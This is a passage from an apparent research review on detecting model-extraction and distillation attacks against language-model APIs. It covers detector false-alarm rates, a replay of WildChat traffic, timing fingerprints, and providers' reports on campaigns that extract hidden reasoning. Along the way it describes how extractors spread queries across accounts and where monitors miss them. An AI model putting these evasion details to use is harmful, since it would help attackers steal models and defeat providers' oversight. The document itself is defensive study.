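Under the common protocol, which recalibrated both detectors on text, PRADA's false-alarm rate fell from 51.6% to 7.3%, but it still caught only about half of the extraction windows on average. SEAT's false-alarm rate hardly changed, at 13.6%, while its detection rate for pure extraction rose from 15.0% to 100%. The protocol changed the decision unit and the direction of the alarm as well as the threshold, so these figures don't isolate the effect of recalibration. They suggest that a provider who moves a detector from images to text would need to measure both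 rates again.

### Why the discrepancy test has so few false alarms

MMD's false-alarm rate is far below the nominal 5% because the researchers calibrated the threshold on 1,000 scores that each came from a single comparison between two batches, but averaged each test score over 20 reference batches. An average varies less than a single comparison, so it rarely reaches a threshold set from single comparisons.

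In theory, averaging over 20 batches reduces the standard deviation of a benign score by nearly half. If the scores followed a bell curve, the threshold would move from about 1.6 to about 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the false-alarm rate would fall to roughly 0.1%. This agrees fairly well with the experiment, in which Liu and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 5.3% when they used only one reference batch per test window.

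They varied several other settings too. The rows for percentile and window size cover five of the fourteen pairs.

| Setting | False-alarm rate | Detection rate at 5% extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reference batch | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| 5 reference batches | 0.3% | 59.4% |
| 20 reference batches | 0.3% | 60.9% |
| threshold at the 90th percentile | 1.6% | 83.6% |
| threshold at the 95th percentile | 0.0% | 74.4% |
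| windows of 100 queries | at most 1.2% | 1.2% |
| windows of 1,500 queries | at most 1.2% | 74.4% |
| five different encoders | 0.3% to 1.7% | 52.0% to 72.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 calibration scores | 0.0% to 0.6% | 57.6% to 63.4% |

The false-alarm rate varies more than fivefold across encoders. A provider could still tolerate the highest rate, which is 1.7% with e5-small-v2.

Window size mainly affects detection. The random error in the statistic is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries, so a detector can find smaller shifts with a larger window. False alarms stayed rare at every size only because the benign windows contained no real shift.

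The averaging also makes the main table less fair than it looks. It made MMD's effective threshold much stricter than the nominal 5%, while the other detectors had two-sided rules. If those rules left 5% of benign scores beyond each end of the accepted range, the nominal rate for these detectors was 10%. It is fairer to compare MMD using one reference batch with the one-sided versions of the others. The false-alarm rates are then 5.3% for MMD and 4.0% to 7.0% for PRADA, SEAT, CAP and DATE, so MMD has no advantage for benign clients. Its average detection rate is still much higher, at 89.6% against 20.9% to 53.7%. With that margin, MMD could use a stricter threshold to keep its false-alarm rate low, which is in effect what the averaging did.

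The winning detector's designers also made all of these choices for its competitors. They had no obvious reason to handicap the other detectors, and the two-sided rules greatly improved the others' detection rates. But PRADA's or SEAT's designers might have adapted their methods to text differently. The same caution applies to the image tests in which Yao and colleagues reran PRADA alongside their own detector.

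### Extraction in the reference traffic

Calibration from benign traffic assumes that the traffic contains no extraction queries, but a provider's old logs may include some that nobody noticed. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed extraction queries into the reference pool and measured the effect on clean windows.

| Extraction queries in the reference | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 62.7% |
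| 10% | 93.9% |

Clean traffic raises the alarm because the detector measures only the distance between the window and the reference. If 5% of the reference consists of extraction queries, a window without any differs from it by that 5%. The threshold doesn't account for this difference because the provider sets it by comparing reference batches with one another, and those batches all contain about the same share of extraction queries.

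The rule for mixed sources predicts that the discrepancy between a clean window and a reference with 5% extraction equals the discrepancy between a window with 5% extraction and a clean reference. The results seem to fit this prediction. MMD raised an alarm on 62.7% of clean windows in the first case and on 59.0% of mixed windows in the second. At 10% extraction, the figures were 93.9% and 93.7%. The rule also explains the jump between 1% and 5%, since five times the share means 25 times the discrepancy.

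Legitimate traffic can also contaminate the reference. Suppose a large translation agency supplied 5% of a provider's past traffic and then moved to a competitor. If its queries were as distinctive as the extraction queries in these tests, most windows of the remaining clients' traffic would raise an alarm until the provider updated the reference, even though those clients had not changed their behaviour.

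### Benign clients with a different mix of topics

In every pair, the benign test windows came from the same dataset as the reference. The BoolQ test therefore checks whether 1,500 yes/no questions resemble other yes/no questions from the same collection. Clark and colleagues gathered most of these questions by selecting Google searches that began with words such as "is", "did" or "can" and led to a Wikipedia page. The questions average only nine words. Few providers of a general language model have traffic this uniform.

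The 0.3% is therefore the false-alarm rate for clients who differ from past clients only by chance. The study included no clients who query widely, so it does not measure how often the detector would flag them.

MMD raised an alarm on 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the queries came from an extractor. This suggests that a benign client's windows would raise alarms about as often if it sent 90% ordinary queries and 10% on subjects equally far from the reference.

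A client can also stand out when all its queries are on familiar subjects. Suppose 90% of a provider's past queries are about programming and 10% are about law, and an evaluator tests the model on equal numbers of each. The evaluator's share of law queries is 40 percentage points higher than the reference's, so its squared discrepancy from the reference is 0.4² = 0.16 times the squared discrepancy between law and programming. If a window instead drew 10% of its queries from an equally distant source, the multiplier would be 0.1² = 0.01, which is 16 times smaller. Benchmarks often give subjects similar weight, whereas ordinary demand is concentrated on a few, so an evaluator could easily be in this position.

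Prompt templates may also cause false alarms. In the Model-Leeching pair, the extraction queries and the benign queries both use SQuAD questions and differ mainly in the template around the extraction queries. MMD caught every window in which 5% of the queries were extraction queries. But a company that tests a model on SQuAD would probably also put each question into a fixed template, and its queries could then resemble the extractor's more than the benign client's.

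The concern is realistic, since VarDetect, which uses the same statistic, raised alarms on some of Pal and colleagues' benign clients with unfamiliar classes. The test windows in the language-model study were also drawn at random, which satisfies Gretton and colleagues' assumption of independent samples. But real queries arrive in conversations, where one question leads to several more on the same subject, so a window with a few long conversations could differ from the reference even if the provider's clients had not changed. On real weeks of chat traffic, Khilar measured 11.6% false alarms for the same kind of test at a nominal rate of 1%.

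Liu and colleagues could run much of the missing test with the data they already have. Their pairs use eight different benign sources, so each source could supply the reference while the other seven took turns as the benign client, giving 56 combinations. Some of these are realistic, such as a client who moves from SQuAD questions to BoolQ questions, though others may be far-fetched, such as a news agency that starts to use a film-review classifier. They could also draw windows equally from all eight sources, which would imitate a company running a set of benchmarks fairly well. The share of these windows that raised an alarm would be a first estimate of the false-alarm rate for clients who query widely.

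## Replaying real user logs

Nearly all the benign clients in the experiments so far were random draws from a dataset, so their queries didn't reflect the homework deadlines, office routines or changes of interest that real users have. In October 2026, Khilar instead replayed real people's conversations from WildChat as if they were one provider's weekly traffic, and simulated only the extraction.

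The log comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. It has no account names, so Khilar treated each hashed (scrambled) internet address as an account. The replay used only English queries, which make up 53% of the turns according to *WildChat* (2024).

The first stage covered 56 weeks of traffic from April 2023 to April 2024, with about a million queries from 98,331 addresses. Khilar designed the monitor on this traffic and tested it on its last 24 weeks. Khilar then froze the monitor and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, so that it was also tested on traffic that had not influenced its design.

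An account entered the test if it sent at least 10 queries that week, and each test window held between 64 and 364 accounts. To simulate extraction, Khilar replaced 50 of them with accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, usually taken from a published dataset. Each replacement sent about as many queries as an ordinary account, so query volume did not distinguish the two.

### How the monitor finds a group

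Each week, the monitor searches for a suspicious group of accounts in five steps:

1. It summarises each account's topics. An encoder turns the queries into vectors, and several hundred random probes then give each query an arrow of length one. Similar queries get arrows that point in similar directions. The monitor adds up the arrows for each probe. For 100 nearly identical queries the total length is close to 100, but for 100 unrelated ones it is only about 10, because most of the arrows cancel.
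2. It adjusts these totals for the traffic of the previous four weeks, so that an account doesn't look unusual merely for asking about popular topics.
3. It compares every pair of accounts and finds the strongest pattern they share (the top eigenvector of the matrix of similarities). The suspects are the fewest accounts that carry half of this pattern's weight.
4. It scores the suspects as a group.
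5. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set from past weeks.

The main version uses a two-scale score:

score = log(concentration at a coarse scale) − log(concentration at a fine scale)

Concentration is 1 for independent queries from ordinary traffic. Coarse concentration rises when queries share a broad subject such as algebra, and fine concentration rises when they are near copies of each other. Suppose two groups both have a coarse concentration of 60. One sends many different algebra problems and has a fine concentration of 2, so its ratio of coarse to fine is 30. The other keeps pasting in the same problem and has a fine concentration of 30, so its ratio is 2 and its score is much lower.

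Khilar expected benign groups to contain many near copies and extraction datasets to contain few. Pasted templates are common in WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson (*Adopt ≠ Adapt*, 2026) traced 4.55% of the conversations in a larger release of WildChat to one template, which asks for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The same kind of request forms a separate cluster on the map of WildChat in *WildVis* (2024).

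Two variants change how the monitor chooses suspects. In the basic version, a single account that asks only about chemistry homework can dominate the shared pattern. "Hollowed selection" prevents this by ignoring each account's similarity to itself and giving all accounts equal weight. "Multi-outlier selection" scores a group for each of up to 20 shared patterns and keeps the highest score.

### Thresholds from whole past weeks

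The monitor sets its threshold by scoring complete past weeks of benign traffic. It scores 40 windows from each of the preceding eight weeks, which gives 320 scores, and about three exceed a 1% threshold. All three may come from the same unusual week. The two variants use all earlier weeks instead of the last eight.

Thresholds set once on early weeks had a false-alarm rate of 12% instead of 1%. Khilar's explanation is that the later weeks had more extreme individual users than any calibration week and that the overall mix of topics had changed a lot. An earlier test compared three ways of setting the threshold, using eight held-out weeks and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

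| Source of the threshold | False-alarm rate, 100 accounts | False-alarm rate, 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| early weeks only | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| recent weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| recent weeks, each compared with the weeks just before it | 3.4% | 28.7% |

Logs from recent weeks were enough to control false alarms in the small windows but not in the large ones. A larger window has less random noise, so the same drift in topics is probably more likely to push its score over the threshold.

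The main comparison used recent weeks and a nominal rate of 1%. The extraction queries came from MetaMathQA, a dataset of computer-generated mathematics problems.

| Detector | What it scores | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale | the most suspicious group | 0.7% | 93% |
| Fraudar | groups that concentrate on the same topics | 2.9% | at most 1% |
| Global stream | all accounts together | 4.1% | 71% |
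| Per-account | each account alone | 5.3% | at most 1% |
| Higher Criticism | many weak signals from single accounts | 7.5% | at most 1% |
| Simple spectral test | the strength of the shared pattern | 7.8% | 19% |
| Discrepancy test (MMD) | all traffic against past traffic | 11.6% | 60% |

The discrepancy test had a far higher false-alarm rate than the 0.3% that Liu and colleagues measured, because the topics in a real week differ from those of the previous month. The two-scale score is much less sensitive to such changes because it is a ratio within one group.

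That stability is the two-scale detector's main advantage. When Khilar used hindsight to give each detector a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, the two-scale detector caught 80% of campaigns, the global stream 70% and the discrepancy test 58%. A provider doesn't have this hindsight, so the gap is larger in practice.

Over the 17 later weeks, the false-alarm rate stayed fairly close to the nominal 1% for all three versions of the monitor. A simple scan for topics with unusually high volume did much worse in two of the three settings.

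| Setting | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier | Topic-volume scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main setting, 64 to 252 accounts | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| a second encoder | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| whole weeks, 260 to 469 accounts | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.3% |

Khilar advises providers to plan for about twice the nominal rate. All the false alarms in the main setting came from two or three of the 17 weeks, so one more bad week could have changed the rates considerably. Hollowed selection had no false alarms in 960 windows from the development period, but those windows came from only 24 weeks, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

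### Why shuffled accounts look too innocent

A provider with too few past weeks of logs might create artificial weeks by drawing accounts at random from the whole year. Suppose 30 students ask about the same homework in one week of October. They form a tight group in the real log, but an artificial week would usually include at most one of them. The provider would conclude that such groups don't occur, set the threshold too low, and get a false alarm at the next deadline.

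Khilar measured this error in a simulation with image queries. Some benign accounts formed clusters of ten that sent half their queries to one narrow region, and a fifth of accounts followed a weekly trend. With thresholds set using independently drawn accounts, the spectral test had a false-alarm rate of 31% and the global test raised an alarm every time. Setting thresholds using whole past windows reduced the rate to 0.6%.

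Shuffling is still useful for measuring how much benign accounts vary together. Khilar divided the strength of the shared pattern in real weeks by its strength after shuffling the queries across accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks, barely above chance, but 2.22 in the later weeks (3.06 with the second encoder). If a provider had measured its benign traffic only once, the measurement would have been out of date within months.

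The kinds of requests people make also change over time. Hicke and Tomlinson found that requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55% of WildChat conversations between 2023 and 2024, while simple look-ups fell from 32% to 17%. They also studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals changed very little, and that most of the change came from newcomers with different habits. If this is also true of companies that buy access to a model, false alarms caused by drift would fall mainly on new clients, who have no record of legitimate use.

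### A mathematics benchmark from a few accounts

Khilar also tested the monitor on a customer who runs a benchmark through 3 or 10 accounts, which is benign but looks much like extraction. The benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the share of weeks in which the added traffic set off an alarm.

| Added traffic | Two-scale, development weeks | Two-scale, later weeks | Hollowed, later weeks |
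|---|---|---|---|
| benign GSM8K run, 3 accounts | 79% to 80% | 88% | 34% |
| benign GSM8K run, 10 accounts | 79% to 80% | 87% | 100% |
| extraction with MetaMathQA, 50 accounts | 79% to 93% | 86% | 100% |

The two-scale detector flagged the evaluators about as often as the extractors. Hollowed selection flagged the group of three less often, presumably because it responds to many accounts acting together, but its rate of 34% is still about 18 times its ordinary false-alarm rate.

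The 0.7% and 1.8% rates exclude these alarms because they were measured on weeks without an added benchmark run. If a customer ran GSM8K in 10% of benign weeks, and the monitor raised an alarm in 80% of those weeks and 0.7% of the rest, the overall false-alarm rate would be 8.6%. If the provider recalibrated the monitor on weeks that include benchmark runs, it would miss most extraction that looks like those runs, because of the a/p limit.

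Several results support Khilar's conclusion that the monitor detects a coordinated shift in topic and cannot determine whether anybody is extracting the model. In one comparison, the monitor flagged extraction with human-written GSM8K questions in 94% of weeks and extraction with generated problems in 79%. Adding exact repeats, which should have made the extractor look more like a benign group, lowered detection only from 79% to 73%. Khilar also tried a classifier that distinguishes dataset questions from ordinary chat, but the accounts that looked most like a dataset were benign in every week.

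An alarm could lead to a second check before any penalty. In a simulation, Khilar slowed flagged accounts in randomly chosen weeks to see whether their work moved to other accounts. Extractors who reassigned their work failed this check, but a benign team with a shared queue also failed it in 82% to 98% of runs. The check also harms clients directly, because at the precision measured in larger populations, it would throttle some 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each detection.

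### Narrow benchmarks and broad ones

The GSM8K evaluator sends only school mathematics queries, so it is not a wide-ranging client. When benign groups instead ran MMLU, which covers many subjects, the two-scale detector raised an alarm in only 2% to 7% of weeks. This is still several times the ordinary rate of 0.7%, though the difference is uncertain with only 24 weeks of data.

Extraction campaigns followed the same pattern. The table gives the two-scale detector's results on the development weeks.

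| Source of the queries | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| generated mathematics problems | 93% |
| generated programming tasks | 62% |
| real users' queries from one narrow cluster | 12% |
| generated instructions on many subjects | 1% |
| random real users' queries | 1% |

The 12% result suggests that a narrow focus isn't enough to set off the detector reliably. Those queries were concentrated, but ordinary users were already asking similar things. A group's queries also have to be about something rare in the rest of the traffic.

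Very large groups can be an exception. In an earlier test with 100 accounts and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, Khilar compared campaigns that drew queries from one of 30 topic clusters with campaigns that drew them from one of 10 broader clusters. With 5,000 queries, the monitor flagged 94% of the narrow campaigns and 21% of the broad ones. With 20,000 queries, which made up 94% of all traffic in the window, it flagged 93% of the broad ones. A benign client that supplied nearly all of a provider's traffic might also be flagged, even if its queries were broad.

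This monitor looks much safer than a coverage detector for most clients who query widely, but evaluators who query narrowly should worry about false alarms. Khilar didn't run a coverage detector on the same weeks of logs, so the replay can't show how many real accounts one would have flagged.

### False alarms that build up over time

Because the monitor runs every week, even a weekly false-alarm rate of 1% gives a growing chance of at least one false alarm. Khilar followed benign traffic in the later period and found that a quarter of the runs had at least one alarm within 16 weeks. If weeks are independent and the true weekly rate is 1.8%, the expected share is about the same, at 1 − 0.982¹⁶, or 25%. Over a year it would be 61%.

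A provider can instead limit the probability that a false alarm ever occurs. The method is called a conformal test martingale, and it starts with a total of 1. Each week, the provider calculates p, roughly the share of past benign scores at least as high as the new one, and multiplies the total by

e(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches 100. As long as benign weeks keep resembling past ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the provider watches.

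An average week, with p = 0.5, multiplies the total by about 0.64, so the evidence weakens. With 320 past scores, the smallest possible p is 1/321, which multiplies the total by 9.4. Two such weeks bring the total to 89, just short of an alarm, and a third takes it past 800, so even blatant extraction can't trigger an alarm before the third week.

In Khilar's tests, the two-scale detector typically caught the mathematics campaign in week 3 under this rule and in week 1 under the ordinary one. The extractor had sent about 4,900 queries by the time it was caught, instead of 1,640. A small model trained on the larger set of answers gained 12.7 percentage points on GSM8K, compared with 8.8 points for the smaller set. Khilar didn't measure the delay for hollowed selection, the version a provider would probably prefer.

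The slower rule should help a company that runs a benchmark once, because one unusual week can't raise an alarm by itself. It may not help a company that repeats the benchmark every week as a regression test much, since those weeks could raise the total as quickly as extraction does, at least until they become part of the history.

### How far the replay resembles a provider's traffic

The simulated extractors made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in a window. At a provider with 100,000 accounts, 50 extractors would be 0.05%. This difference mostly inflates the detection rates, but it also affects the benchmark result, because three evaluators stand out more among a few hundred accounts than among 100,000. When Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks into a population of 10,000, the two-scale detector no longer found any of the 50 extractors. It would presumably miss many benchmark runs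 too.

Larger populations also made false alarms harder to control. In pooled populations of up to 1,000 accounts, the actual false-alarm rates were between 14% and 90%. For populations above 5,000, the lowest rate was 5%, against a nominal rate of 1%. Khilar estimates that multi-outlier selection would flag about 160 benign accounts a week at a provider with 100,000 accounts.

An internet address is also a poor substitute for an account, because a whole office may share one and one person may use several. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, which had produced 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 each. In a replay, such an address looks like a single client with very many interests, much as a reseller does.

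WildChat's users aren't typical of chatbot users either. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users' tasks and subjects most resembled those of Copilot's most active users. And a few large clients may dominate business traffic. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that most models on a production platform received most of their traffic from relatively few users. A new project by one of those users could shift the whole week's traffic, which is much less likely in a log of many small users.

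All the replay results come from one author, Khilar, who did publish the code and a list of 184 predictions recorded before the experiments. Of those predictions, 74 failed.

### Request times from a production platform

A monitor could ignore topics and look at when requests arrive. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, tested this on WildChat and on logs from Chutes, a public platform that runs language models. The idea is that accounts controlled by one program often take turns. One of the statistics is

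R = variance of the group's total activity / sum of the accounts' separate variances

If two accounts take turns so that exactly one is always busy, their total never varies and R is 0. For independent accounts, R is about 1.

WildChat doesn't record when users sent their requests, so Khilar estimated the times. No random group of accounts had an R below 0.85 in six-hour windows, but about 30% did in one-hour windows. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore be safe for six-hour windows but useless for one-hour windows. Shuffling was a problem here too, because benign control groups exceeded a strict limit 2.3 times as often as they should have when thresholds were based on randomly shifted timelines.

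The Chutes logs record real start and finish times. Khilar used three separate hours of these logs, each with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. After Khilar adjusted part of the classifier to each hour's traffic, it flagged 1 to 8 of every 200 random groups of busy accounts. A fixed threshold on two other timing statistics flagged 0% of groups in one held-out hour and 4% in the other, against a target of at most 1%.

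Some of those alarms may have had a real cause. Khilar found one set of 46 accounts and another of 56 that received requests in strict rotation, but couldn't tell who ran them or whether they were doing anything wrong. Another 16 accounts each sent exactly 273 requests, at the same moments and to 16 different models, which is what a company comparing models on a benchmark would produce.

In separate live tests, a simulated company that spread one queue of work over ten accounts looked exactly like an extraction campaign. Timing evidence can therefore count against a client for using several accounts, though not for querying widely. Khilar recommends using it only to find more accounts after other evidence has pointed to extraction.

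### How widely real users range

In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured the breadth of real users' queries without running a detector. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 volunteers, sorted the conversations into 40 topics, and calculated each person's Shannon diversity. This is the entropy formula from Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor, applied to the share of a person's conversations on each topic. Someone who divides their conversations equally among three topics has a diversity of ln 3, or 1.1. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, this is like going from 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5. A coverage threshold set in early 2024 might well have flagged many more of these people a year later.

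The volunteers were heavy users, since each needed at least 100 conversations to take part, while about 95% of WildChat's users have only one conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson found the opposite trend on Copilot, where people pursued 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject near the end of their recorded use than at the start. On WildChat, less active users broadened their interests and the most active didn't change significantly. Whether users broaden or narrow their interests seems to depend on the service and the period, so a provider would have to measure this on its own clients.

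Users also differ widely in how many topics they ask about. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) examined 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. One user's queries fell into only 4 topic clusters, mostly about history and government, while the broadest user's fell into nearly five times as many.

People may vary their wording less than their subjects. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 7,955 WildChat users and found that within a few conversations they settled on a limited set of phrasings, which they reused for much more varied tasks. An encoder that responds strongly to phrasing could therefore make a person with many interests look narrower than an encoder that responds mainly to subject would.

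There is less evidence on companies, although they are more likely than individuals to run benchmarks or index large collections. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, analysed more than 17 million messages from over 1,500 organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise. Firms used it for tasks including writing, technical work, communication and summarising information, and they differed widely in how broadly they used it and for what purposes. These categories are too coarse to show how much of the embedding space a firm's queries cover, since two firms that both use a model for "writing" could cover very different shares.

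## What operators of deployed systems report

Companies that sell access to models see the real traffic that outside researchers have to simulate or borrow, and their detectors act on real accounts. In 2026 several of these companies outlined how they recognise extraction, but breadth of queries plays little part in their descriptions. Anthropic's published false-alarm rate is for a different behaviour, trying to obtain the model's hidden reasoning.

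### Signals in prompts, accounts and volume

In February, Anthropic described three distillation campaigns that it attributed to the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns sent more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. One such request looks ordinary, but the pattern becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Anthropic lists concentrated volume, repetitive structure and content that is especially valuable for training as hallmarks of distillation.

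Other signals link the accounts to each other. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic also attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms.

The number of queries per account would have been a weak signal by itself. The February figures average about 670 queries per account, fewer than a company would send in one run of a thousand-question benchmark. Later campaigns were larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Even at that peak, the average was below 860 a day per account, which a client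 indexing a document collection could easily exceed.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI recommended further signals in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. In the advisory's summary, they tell companies to look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and to monitor how heavily clients use their subscriptions, whether new accounts go straight to maximum usage, and whether traffic reaches the scale of a large enterprise.

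OpenAI's September post describes a campaign to extract "protected reasoning", the internal record a model keeps while it works through a task. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published later, in November, treats protecting individual requests and responses separately from investigating coordinated campaigns.

Benign clients could show most of these signals. The last column of the table gives plausible examples, none of which comes from the organisations.

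| Signal | Described or recommended by | Benign client who might show it |
|---|---|---|
| many variations of one prompt | Anthropic | a company that runs regression tests |
| using the model to grade answers against a rubric | Anthropic | a company that checks its own chatbot's answers |
| linked accounts with coordinated timing | Anthropic | a company that spreads one job over several accounts |
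| attempts to obtain hidden reasoning | Anthropic, OpenAI | a tutoring service that asks for every step |
| maximum usage from a new account | NSA, CISA and FBI | a company that tests a model before buying |
| enterprise-scale throughput | NSA, CISA and FBI | a client who indexes a large archive |

A client's quick switch to a new model could also cause a false alarm. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Companies whose business is comparing models would probably shift their traffic in much the same way on release day.

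### How much breadth counts

Anthropic's hallmarks of an extraction campaign describe a great many queries in a few areas rather than broad querying. A coverage detector with a high threshold might miss such a campaign. Khilar's replay fits this pattern, since its monitor flagged groups running a mathematics benchmark far more often than groups running a benchmark on many subjects.

A campaign can be broad even if each part of it is narrow. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek sought reasoning "across diverse tasks". The NSA, CISA and FBI list nine kinds of knowledge and capability that DeepSeek extracted from US models, including legal work, creative writing, coaching and answering questions. If one team collected all of these through linked accounts, the accounts' combined coverage might be high.

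Providers also have reason not to publish every feature their detectors use, so coverage could be one input among many. The published descriptions suggest only that a client with wide but varied queries is less likely to be flagged by the signals providers emphasise than a client who sends one template thousands of times. A wide-ranging client could still set off an alarm for other reasons, such as querying at full speed from a new account.

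### Which cases providers publish

The published cases are a selected group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven kinds of harm and includes a chapter on distillation. The company says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. That selection suits a report meant to warn other developers, but large, blatant campaigns are probably the easiest to classify correctly, so they give little idea of how a detector handles borderline accounts.

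Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the published cases were extraction by the parties named. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI linked parts of the campaign it reported to people associated with Moonshot without giving hard evidence. Anthropic gives more detail about its February attributions, such as metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it does not release the underlying records. In these cases the provider both raises the alarm and decides whether it was correct, whereas researchers who simulate clients know the true label of every query.

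The labels may also reflect how somebody obtained access rather than whether they were extracting a model. Anthropic calls the accounts in these campaigns fraudulent, and one network of more than 20,000 such accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some of those customers presumably just wanted to use Claude and weren't extracting anything, but a provider that closed the network for breaking its terms would have no reason to count them as false alarms.

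Anthropic and OpenAI both want stronger export controls, and alarming accounts of distillation help them argue for these. But providers also have a commercial incentive to avoid bans, because they lose a paying customer whether the client is benign or an extractor. Anthropic says that refusing extractors' traffic has cost it meaningful revenue.

### Why hidden reasoning became a target

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question, and providers often show clients only a summary. The full reasoning is much better training material than the summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports Anthropic's measurements of the difference. A model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, while a model trained on summaries scored 71.8%. 新智元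 reports that in a similar OpenAI comparison on cybersecurity tests, the models trained on full reasoning also generally did better.

Requests for a model's hidden reasoning give providers a signal that has little to do with how many subjects a client asks about. A benign client may have a reason to ask about thousands of subjects, but fewer benign clients need the hidden reasoning on any of them.

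The first defence described in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) restricts everyone's access to reasoning, whether or not they look suspicious. For example, clients with programming accounts created after 31 August can't edit certain earlier parts of a conversation on the newer models. Such a rule has no false-alarm rate because it doesn't flag anyone, but it still burdens benign clients, some of whom had to update their software.

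The second defence is a classifier that examines requests and blocks attempts to obtain protected reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face stricter usage limits and possibly a ban. Anthropic says it has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, many of them less than two hours after a campaign began.

Anthropic estimates that these measures reduced the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (Radar Digital, 2026) notes that this is an internal estimate. It covers reasoning taken by clients Anthropic has identified as distillers, so it would omit any that Anthropic failed to identify. The estimate also measures how much extraction the defences stop, and a provider could improve it by blocking more benign requests.

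### The false-positive rate below 0.1%

According to 许, the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, close to that of the safeguard Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. The classifier works in two stages. Typically in such designs, the first stage uses little compute and scans every request, and a more thorough second stage examines only the requests that the first one flags. If the first stage flagged 2% of benign requests and the second wrongly confirmed 4% of those, the combined false-positive rate would be 0.08%.

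The figure is encouraging, but what it means for clients depends on whether it is a share of requests, conversations or accounts, which neither 许 nor Radar Digital specifies. Suppose a provider has 100,000 benign clients, and each sends 1,000 requests in 50 conversations. The table shows the results if the rate is exactly 0.1% and errors are independent.

| What the rate counts | Wrong alarms | Benign clients with at least one |
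|---|---|---|
| requests | 100,000 | about 63,200 |
| conversations | 5,000 | about 4,900 |
| accounts | 100 | 100 |

The number of affected clients differs by a factor of more than 600. Real errors aren't independent, because a client whose prompts resemble extraction will set off the classifier repeatedly. If the rate is per request, fewer clients would therefore be affected than the table shows, but each would be wrongly blocked many more times.

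The method for deciding that a positive is false matters just as much. One method is to run the classifier on traffic that the provider assumes is benign and count every alarm as an error. Any extraction hidden in that traffic would make the rate look too high. Another is to have reviewers read a sample of blocked requests. Reviewers can tell fairly well whether a request asks for hidden reasoning, but the request may not reveal what the client wants it for. If a curious programmer asks for the reasoning with no plan to train a model, a reviewer could reasonably call the block correct, even though the programmer is a benign client. A classifier can therefore have a very low false-positive rate for detecting requests for hidden reasoning and a higher one for identifying clients who are extracting the model.

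The figure also measures only the classifier's performance, not the error rate of Anthropic's account bans, which may rest on payment records, linked accounts and other evidence. It doesn't show how a coverage detector would perform on the same traffic either. For example, a museum that sent pictures of its whole collection would have high coverage, but its requests would contain very little that a classifier for reasoning extraction would flag.

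### Charges for blocked requests

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for certain requests that its safeguards block before Claude responds. Anthropic says it charges only when the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. According to Radar Digital, this limit applies to each category of blocked request separately, and distillation is one of those categories. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier wrongly blocks a very small share of requests, so some legitimate clients will pay for requests that got no answer.

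The condition gives Anthropic a reason to keep its classifiers accurate, since it can't charge for blocks by a less accurate one. But Anthropic measures the rate itself, and the average for a whole category can be low even when the rate for particular clients is high. Suppose 1% of benign requests come from tutoring services and similar tools that ask a model to explain its steps. If the classifier wrongly blocked 5% of their requests and 0.01% of everyone else's, the overall rate would be about 0.06%. Anthropic would meet the condition, and these clients would pay for one unanswered request in every 20 they sent. The condition also doesn't limit the share of charged blocks that are mistakes, which depends on how common extraction is.

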